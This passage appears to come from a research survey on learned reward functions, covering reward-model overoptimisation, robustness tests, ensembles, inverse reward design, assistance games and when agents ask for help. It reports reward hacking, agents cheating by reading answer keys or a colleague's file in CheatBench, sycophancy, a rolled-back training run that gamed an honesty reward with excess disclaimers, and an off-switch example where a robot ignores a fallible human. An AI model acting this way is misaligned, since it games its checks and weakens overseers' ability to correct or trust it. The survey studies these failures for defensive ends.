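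*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems where a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. On ten robot-arm tasks, most of these systems produced rewards at an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But among the rewards the systems wrote, distance was almost uncorrelated with the trained policies' scores (−0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on another set). EPIC's bound concerns optimal policies, and when training time is limited, a less faithful reward can probably produce a better policy if it is easier to learn from. EPIC therefore seems more useful for rejecting terrible rewards than for choosing between decent ones.

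The reference reward may also be wrong, so a small distance from it doesn't show that a learned reward is good. In the same study, scripted humanoids earned high reference rewards for walking and crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

### Inspecting a learned reward

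Outside benchmarks there is usually no reference reward to compare a learned one against, since a designer who had one wouldn't need to learn it. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) therefore looked at what the reward model responds to. They hoped this would be easier than understanding a policy, because a goal like "get to the airport" is often simpler than the route. They calculated how much each pixel affects the predicted reward, blurred parts of the image to see whether the prediction changed, and tested their guesses on images they edited by hand.

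One reward model was trained on correct labels in a small grid, where the agent earned 1 for covering a goal square and 0 otherwise. The inspection suggested that the model gave 1 whenever no goal square was visible, which works in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. Edited images confirmed this. The model gave about 1 when the goal was deleted, and about 0 when a second goal was added, even if the agent had reached the first.

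In the Atari game Seaquest, another reward model relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to help predict the reward, and the model for that game attended to the ball.

It is hard to tell from such an inspection how much harm a fault will do. The flawed grid reward still trained a good policy in a maze with two goals, although its scores there were wrong. In Seaquest, policies trained on the learned reward earned 712 points with the display and 540 without it, a smaller drop than one might expect from removing the model's main source of information. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the flawed grid reward would lead the agent straight to an object that deleted all the goals, if the grid contained one.

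Similar methods work on the reward models used to train language models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined which single-token answers ten public reward models scored highest and lowest. One prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. At most one of two conflicting rankings can match a given person's preferences, so disagreement between models is a warning sign even when no reference reward is available.

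### Testing reward models on unfamiliar text

Reward models for language are usually tested on a fixed set of prompts, each with better and worse answers. The model is right when it scores the better answer higher. These tests take little compute, but a model that does well on them may not do as well on new text. *RewardBench 2* (Smith, Hajishirzi and Lambert, 2025) is a harder test built from new human prompts, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the widely used original RewardBench.

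Rewording alone can mislead a reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) applied 28 transformations meant to preserve the meaning of the test items, and accuracy fell substantially for both small and large models. They included paraphrasing and, according to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), converting text to speech and back. Of seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations. A developer who chose a model by its original rank could easily miss a more accurate one for messier text.

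Training can make reward models more robust. In the reWordBench experiments, a reward model trained to give paraphrases similar scores also became more robust to other transformations. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained reward models for the worst case among all data distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. Accuracy improved up to a distance of 0.2 and then fell, because training had to account for too many kinds of shift at once.

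Developers want these scores mainly to predict which reward model will train the best system. Smith and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate highly with later performance. The correlation looks much weaker for the preferences of individual users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its ranking of reward models with their ranking in use and found a correlation of 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.37 when it trained the language model by reinforcement learning. Two other benchmarks of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. A fixed test can show only that a reward model is accurate on the kind of data in the test, and Skalse and colleagues point out that optimising the reward changes the data the reward model has to score.

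## Checking what happens when the agent optimises the learned reward

A fixed test can't show what will happen when a policy trains on a reward model, because training moves the policy towards any behaviour that the model overrates. Testers therefore also need to train a policy on the reward model and judge the result by a standard other than that model.

### The policy as an attacker

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the general case for worrying about this. It divides an alignment scheme into a main system, which will act in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. When the helper is a reward model, the argument goes roughly like this:

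1. A moderately resourced attacker can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task.
2. A reward model is such a system.
3. Training pushes the policy towards anything that raises the reward model's score, including behaviour the model overrates by mistake.
4. Training searches well enough to find such behaviour.
5. So the policy will end up exploiting the reward model unless something prevents it.

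The first premise generalises from experience: according to the essay, no known system that solved a non-trivial problem had withstood a well-resourced attack. The Go results fit this pattern. The third premise is close to a definition of reinforcement learning. Because of it, the essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for policies trained on a reward model but only low to medium for policies that imitate demonstrations, since imitation gives a policy little incentive to exploit another model. Tools that only audit a finished system are also rated low to medium, because developers still create some pressure to exploit the tool if they keep adjusting the training until the system passes.

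The fourth premise is the most doubtful. An adversary in Go is rewarded only for beating its victim. A language model trained to be helpful can raise its score either by being more helpful or by exploiting a mistake in the reward model, and it will exploit the mistake only if training finds it and doing so earns more reward than being helpful does. How closely the policy resembles an attacker therefore depends on how much it searches, which inputs it can reach, and whether anyone corrects the reward model during training.

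The search can be simple. As the essay points out, many algorithms that find adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) distinguishes exploits in ordinary language, such as overly long answers that reward models score highly, from attacks that use meaningless text. In one earlier attack of the second kind, structured gibberish disrupted an evaluation's template and earned high scores even for trivial models. A policy that starts out writing fluent English already produces answers of different lengths, so it can easily learn during training that longer ones score better. It is much less likely to produce a particular string of nonsense. A gibberish attack therefore proves that the reward model has an error, but not that a policy would find it in ordinary training.

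### Low error, high regret

Suppose answers are worth between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores them all correctly except for one type, which is worthless but gets a score of 2. If this type makes up one in 10,000 training answers, the model's average training error is only 0.0002, and a test on 1,000 answers drawn the same way would probably miss the fault. But the policy with the highest possible score gives only these worthless answers. Its true return is 0 when it could have been 1, so its regret is 1, the maximum possible.

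Whether a real policy exploits the reward model's errors depends on how hard it optimises. The simplest way to optimise a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If faulty answers are as rare in the policy's output as in the training data, the best of 10 answers will be faulty about 0.1% of the time. With the same reward model, the best of 10,000 will be faulty 63% of the time.

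Low average error in the learned reward limits regret only if the data cover what the optimised policy will do. The regret bound for the EPIC distance depends on the same condition.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that this can happen with rewards learned from comparisons. In their main experiment, a policy controlled the simulated HalfCheetah robot while a reward model learned from synthetic comparisons of its behaviour. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the policy trained between rounds, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. Longer runs produced better policies. But when they froze each reward model and trained new policies on it from random weights, the reward models from the longest runs produced the worst policies.

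McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons from the long runs showed too little bad behaviour. Late in those runs the policy was mostly doing well, so the reward model learned little about how to get from poor performance to good, which is the guidance a new policy needs. They found no significant effect of this kind in a much smaller environment, so it may depend on the task.

These results are a good reason to make retraining a standard test. While a policy and its reward model train together, new comparisons can correct the reward model's errors in the states the policy visits. Those corrections stop once the reward model is frozen, so a developer can't assume from the first policy's success that the model will also work with a stronger learning algorithm or a different network.

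### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its output, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest, then optimised a language model against each one.

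To measure how far the language model had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. A policy that always gives an answer that it used to give once in 1,000 tries has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. Let d be the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, starting from 0, follows

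best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n selection gives a gold score of 1.6 at d = 2 and a maximum of 2.5 at d = 5. The score returns to 0 at d = 10, and after that the policy is worse than it was before any optimisation. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score would miss the decline.

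These values of α and β are only illustrative. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, so this experiment was a real test of it.

For reinforcement learning, the formula has its maximum at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to 0 at about d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also moves much further for the same gain, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

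Random noise in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking high scores then selects for truth and noise equally, so half of any apparent gain is real and the policy never gets worse. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data, and a model that learns this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

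Larger reward models did better, as did those trained on more comparisons, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This counts against the idea that a more capable policy automatically exploits its reward model more, but the evidence is limited because only two sizes were tested. McKinney and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with hand-written rewards, in which a larger policy sometimes did worse on the true objective.

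Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that deliberately manipulate the reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Because the gold score comes from another reward model, the experiments do not capture any difference between what people choose and what they want.

Direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on people's comparisons without first building a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare the trained policies' answers with human-written ones, and found that the win rate fits the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the win rate from declining and may have made the decline worse.

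### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a given question makes a share p of all answers relevant. If the data contain M comparisons and the policy's divergence may not exceed K (which is d²), then the policy can improve on the starting average by at most roughly

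σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

The bound has two parts. First, a policy that stays within a divergence of K can't favour good answers by more than σ√(2K), even with full information about which answers are good. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so this second limit grows very slowly as comparisons are added.

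A developer should therefore let the divergence grow only as fast as log(pM). Suppose there are M = 100,000 comparisons and a fraction p = 1% of answers are relevant to a question. Then pM is 1,000 and the sensible divergence is about 6.9. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the sensible divergence to 9.2 and increase the maximum gain by about 15%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, had each choose among up to 8,192 answers to 128 new questions, and recorded the highest true reward each reached at any amount of selection. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.

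The slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less certain. A curve based on log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and for the smallest model trained on noisy labels it fit slightly better than the predicted curve. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, and nobody has yet checked the formula with human comparisons or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

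### Penalties and ensembles

The usual defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. According to the FAR.AI essay, language-model developers need this penalty because their reward models give high scores to gibberish, even when the developers update those reward models during training.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given divergence it did not improve the gold score. It did raise the reward model's own score, which widened the gap between apparent and real performance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer can use a penalty to stop near the peak gold score but not to raise that peak, and still needs an independent measure to find it.

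A limit on average divergence also does little to prevent rare behaviour. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries. A policy that always gives it has a divergence of 13.8, which a strict limit would rule out. But a policy that gives it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of about 0.08, which would be well within any limit that leaves room for useful training.

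Another defence is to train several reward models and average their scores. In parts of the environment that the data don't cover, each model's output is close to arbitrary, and one may by chance give a huge score to something worthless. Suppose the best real behaviour scores 3, and one of five models gives 10 to a useless square that the others score at 0. The average for that square is 2, so the policy now gets a higher score from the real behaviour.

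McKinney and colleagues saw this in a small environment with two rooms, where the agent earned a reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely entered the other room, so the reward models had little data about it. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble hardly changed how well the original policies did, so testing only those policies would not have shown its benefit.

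Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share. If people in the training data preferred longer answers, every model in the ensemble will probably learn to reward length. This fits the results for language models. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues conclude, in the title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Fresh comparisons and hardened reward models

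Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns about the behaviour it now has to score. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to k rounds of training with a new reward model in each:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that reaches d = 7.4 ends with a gold score of 0. Two rounds that cover the same total distance end with 2.6, and four rounds with 5.1. These predictions assume that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. They can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

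Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use fresh comparisons more sparingly. They train a policy on a hand-written reward function, compare the policy's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, and learn a correction to add to the original reward. The method assumes that the original reward is right wherever it agrees with the comparisons. Where it disagrees, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, because hand-written rewards usually fail by scoring some behaviour too highly. In traffic control, for example, rewarding a high average speed can lead cars to block the on-ramps to a motorway.

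On a set of tasks designed to provoke this kind of failure, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the comparisons were synthetic, generated from the true reward with random errors. Real people can also make systematic mistakes, in which case fresh comparisons may not help. According to the FAR.AI essay, a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to fool the people too. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

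Researchers can also search for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly and that are unlike the reward model's training data. This worked even on a state-of-the-art reward model with 340 billion parameters. When they added these answers to the reward model's training, policies trained with the new reward model improved more steadily.

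*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits. Language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters tended to drift less from their starting points when trained on hardened reward models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger hardening made no significant difference to the judge's preferences. The judge is a weak point in this experiment because it may favour some of the same superficial features that reward models do.

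In Go, hardened programs usually beat the attack they had trained on and then lost to a new one. These experiments also include a new attack of sorts, because they train a policy on the hardened reward model. This attack is mild, since the policy has other ways to raise its score and a penalty keeps it near its starting point. Training a second dedicated attacker against the hardened model would be a more demanding test.

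### Learned rewards, coded graders and current agents

Developers now train many language-model agents on tasks with an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. The reward then comes from code instead of a trained network, and it fails in different ways. A test suite may miss a case, or the agent may find the answer key on the computer it is using. Collecting more human comparisons would not fix either problem.

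The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* divides the faults of learned rewards into two kinds. Generalisation error occurs when people judged correctly but the reward model extends their judgements wrongly to new cases. Label error occurs when the people judged wrongly, perhaps because they had too little time or saw only part of the work. Ensembles and adversarial training mostly address generalisation error. Because of label error, a reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still teach a policy to write reports with well-hidden mistakes.

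The main concern in the agenda about coded graders is that if developers fix each exploit as they find it, the exploits that are hardest to catch may remain, and training could then select for them.

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released that September, measures how often current agents take such shortcuts. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, contains a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating, and defines what counts as cheating. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does.

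The table gives results for three of the ten categories and the average of all ten. In the mathematics tasks, the agent can open a planted archive that supposedly contains the proof. In the software tasks, it can look for the existing fix in the project's history. The sycophancy score instead measures how far the agent's probability estimates shift towards the user's views or interests, as a percentage of the largest possible shift.

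| Agent | Mathematics | Software | Sycophancy | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82% | 50% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 10% | 9% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 0% | 9% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 53% | 20% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 0% | 12% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 68% | 35% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 5% | 16% | 75% |
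| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 15% | 11% | 78% |

Sycophancy is the category most closely connected to learned rewards. Phan and colleagues cite research showing that people's judgements can favour agreeable answers, and that optimising a model for those judgements can make it less truthful. The error is in the labels, since the reward model is right about what people prefer. The other categories mostly measure whether an agent will look for an answer it was supposed to work out, so they are weak evidence about the quality of any reward model.

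GPT-6 Sol never cheated on the software tasks but cheated every time in four other categories. Developers may have worked harder to stop cheating in software, where it is well known, though the benchmark can't show whether this explains the difference. The results suggest that an agent's not cheating on one kind of task is weak evidence that it won't cheat on another.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases, averaged over nine categories, when run in its developer's own software, and in 97% when run in a general-purpose framework. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. Adding "Don't cheat!" often helped but didn't reliably prevent it. A low cheating rate is weak reassurance, because it shows only that the agent passed up the opportunities the researchers had planted.

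Even so, some of this behaviour goes beyond anything in the 2022 experiments. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened it in the next step. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and were less likely to act on those they found. Gao and colleagues had expected deliberate manipulation to become possible as models improved. Agents that can search a computer for the grader's files have at least some of the skills needed for it.

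CheatBench tests finished agents, so it can't show directly that training taught them to exploit a reward. The best recent evidence that training can do this comes from a run that Anthropic rolled back, which Phan and colleagues describe. The agents had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and had raised their scores on an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. An honesty reward depends on a person's or model's judgement of what honesty looks like, so the disclaimers probably exploited something much closer to a flaw in a learned reward than to a bug in a coded test. As the FAR.AI argument predicts, the agents had found behaviour that the reward wrongly scored as honest, and training reinforced it.

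## Acting when the learned preferences may not cover the situation

An agent in use will eventually meet something that nobody thought about during training, however carefully developers test its learned reward. The reward function will still give it a score, but the score may be meaningless. An agent that can tell which scores to trust can avoid the unfamiliar thing or ask someone about it instead of acting on a score that may be wrong.

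### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. In its example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer writes a reward for these terrains and checks that the robot behaves well on maps that contain them. Later the robot encounters lava. A reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

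The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If r is the reward the designer intends and r̃ is the one they write, then

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r))

Here V(r̃, r) is the return, scored by r, that an agent optimising r̃ would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward:

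P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) · P(r)

Lava never appears in training, so V stays the same whatever value r assigns to lava. If the robot's prior P(r) allows lava to be worth anything from −10 to 10, the stated reward doesn't narrow that range. The robot can still infer something about grass from the stated reward, because a designer who liked grass would probably have written a different one.

The exact calculation requires too much computation because the robot would have to work out how an agent would behave under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. In the first, the robot considers only a sample of those rewards. In the second, it works out what behaviour the stated reward leads to in training, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

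### The lava experiments

An agent that maximises expected reward over a distribution of candidate rewards acts exactly as if their average were certainly correct, so the distribution alone doesn't make it cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of candidate rewards and chose the route with the best worst-case score across the sample.

Choosing the action with the highest worst-case score requires the candidate rewards to share a zero point. Suppose one candidate gives 4 for action A and 3 for B, while another gives 1 for A and 2 for B. The worst scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot picks B. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's scores doesn't change which action that candidate favours, but the worst scores are now 4 for A and 3 for B, so the robot picks A. In the team's tests, the best zero point was the average behaviour in training. Another option is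 to score the starting position as zero under every candidate, but the robot then tends to stay put when it is very uncertain.

The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could identify each kind of ground directly, and inverse reward design reliably kept it out of the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, some new squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could end up at these squares, while the cautious robot preferred targets that both sensors agreed on.

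A harder version replaced the labels with 50 noisy numbers for each square, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers, the cautious robot still avoided lava. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and was fairly likely to call at least one lava square a target. Uncertainty about the reward helps much less if an earlier stage has already given something unfamiliar a familiar label.

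### How cautious to be

Suppose an agent can save 2 points by taking a shortcut over unknown ground. There is a 90% chance that the ground is harmless and a 10% chance that the agent loses 50 points by crossing it. The agent can also give up 1 point to ask someone who knows the ground, and then cross only if it is harmless.

| Choice | Ground harmless | Ground harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
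| Cross | 2 | −48 | −3 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |

An agent that took its reward literally would cross, because the reward does not cover this ground. An agent that maximises expected value would ask, as it would for any chance of harm between about 2% and 50%. It would cross without asking if the chance were lower, and go round if it were higher.

A worst-case planner would go round if it considered harm possible at all, even if the chance were one in a million. It would also never ask, because in the worst case asking would lower its reward by 1 and it would still have to go round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

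A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the expected value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it in a small grid where the demonstrations leave the reward of one tile uncertain. An agent that plans with the average reward crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around. In the shortcut example with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, this rule would let the agent take the shortcut.

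The person's answer also has to be accurate enough. If the person always recognises harmless ground but mistakes harmful ground for harmless with probability q, asking is worth 0.8 − 4.8q, so it stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 1/6.

### Assistance games

Assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows, extend this reasoning to a whole interaction. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the reward for each step as

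R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's, and θ encodes what the person wants. The assistant tries to maximise the expected return knowing only how likely each θ is, so it has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept corrections. Inverse reward design resembles a very short game in which the person's only move is to write a reward.

The assistant may also have a reason to let the person stop it. In the shortcut example, suppose it starts to cross and a person who knows the ground stops it only if the ground is harmful. Letting the person decide has an expected value of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, which is higher than that of crossing regardless or going round. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell explained that a robot always lets the person switch it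 off if it is uncertain about its objective and believes the person to be perfectly rational.

A little human error breaks this guarantee. Suppose the robot thinks the chance of harm is only 0.1%, and that the person wrongly stops it on harmless ground 10% of the time. Crossing regardless is then worth 1.95 and letting the person decide is worth about 1.80, so the robot ignores the person. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that we should expect a robot's incentive to accept oversight to weaken as it learns more about what people want. This is a problem when the robot's growing confidence is not justified.

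Corrections can also fail because the robot misinterprets them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower. One possible goal requires the next block to go at the side. The other requires one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Someone with the first goal always places a block at the side, and someone with the second does so half the time, so seeing a block placed there only doubles the odds of the first goal. If the robot started out more than two-thirds confident in the second goal, a person with the first goal cannot stop it from building the wrong shape.

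Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose actions partly to communicate. Someone with the second goal could have avoided confusion by placing the block on top, so the robot treats a block at the side as evidence of the first goal. Critics object that this works badly if the person isn't trying to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to people either way. Their proof covers a special class of games in which one action can reveal the goal, and they tested the method on block building.

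Most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. An assistant trained with PPO learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the plan and the person's actions, and uses these predictions in a tree search. Working with a simulated person, it built about 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

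Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke a misplaced block, the first assistant often removed similar ones. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. But the training software had the correct plan and could score every block against it, and outside a game there is usually no such plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge success in other tasks, but that judge would also be a learned model, and training could exploit its errors.

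### Recognising when to ask

An agent can't ask about something unfamiliar that it hasn't noticed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun with an agent that had learned to run right and ignore the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the expert and chose the action whenever the first agent asked for help.

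Five of the rules for asking measured how unsure the policy was about its next action. Two others used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns what normal data look like and gives unusual data a high score. One applied it to the game image and the other to the policy's internal features. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked equally often.

With every method, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help. But under the rules based on uncertainty, it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than these rules and about as well as Deep SVDD.

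Trinh and colleagues also trained two controllers on the test levels to find out how much better an agent could do. The controller that received the game image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the policy's internal features requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges. Both did far better than the other methods, but only the first responded to the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's features don't represent the coin at all, since the agent could earn its reward in training without detecting it. A detector that relies on those features therefore can't detect that the coin has moved.

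Asking the expert for help at random did well partly because the expert could steer the agent towards the coin from almost anywhere. It would be a poor defence against a single dangerous step, since an agent that asks 10% of the time has a 90% chance of not asking at that step.

The follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Controllers trained with access to the test conditions did much better in many environments. Most of them also did better when given the raw observations instead of only the policy's internal signals.

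Novelty detectors can give false alarms. The runner's activations in You Shall Not Pass, for example, were nearly as unusual against a harmless random opponent as against the adversary. An attacker who knows how a detector works could also look for behaviour that it scores as normal.

One reply is to test the detector before relying on it. Danesh and colleagues simulated unfamiliar conditions by training a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks, then letting it ask the fully trained agent for help on the rest. Methods chosen with this simulation performed almost as well as those chosen with the real test conditions. However, the researchers excluded environments where they couldn't make the simulation realistic enough. Better testing also can't help a detector notice something missing from its inputs.

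### Avoiding paralysis

An agent that avoids or asks about everything new will be safe but not much use. Hadfield-Menell's example of asking too much was Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept offering to help people write letters. He thought this failure was mild compared with a catastrophe but would matter commercially.

The shortcut example suggests asking only when the answer is likely to help enough to justify the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model assistants with a method called REVOIR. The model lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question under each, and estimates how much better it could act with the answer than without it. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange.

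In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering task, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards. That makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, but later correction doesn't help with irreversible mistakes, such as an agent driving into lava.

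These users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) provides some evidence from real people. It trained an assistant to ask about the missing details that mattered most. In a preregistered study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, the assistant helped people reproduce reference images more accurately, with fewer questions and in less time.

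*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies agents that can make permanent mistakes. In one example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which without help. The paper proves that an agent that can ask a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. This holds even if the agent never sees the same state twice.

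The proof assumes local generalisation, meaning that what the mentor does in one state is almost as good in a similar one. CoinRun shows how hard it can be to measure similarity, because moving the coin changes only a few pixels but can change which way the agent should go. The guarantee can also take extremely long to become useful. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on total regret over T steps grows in proportion to

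T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

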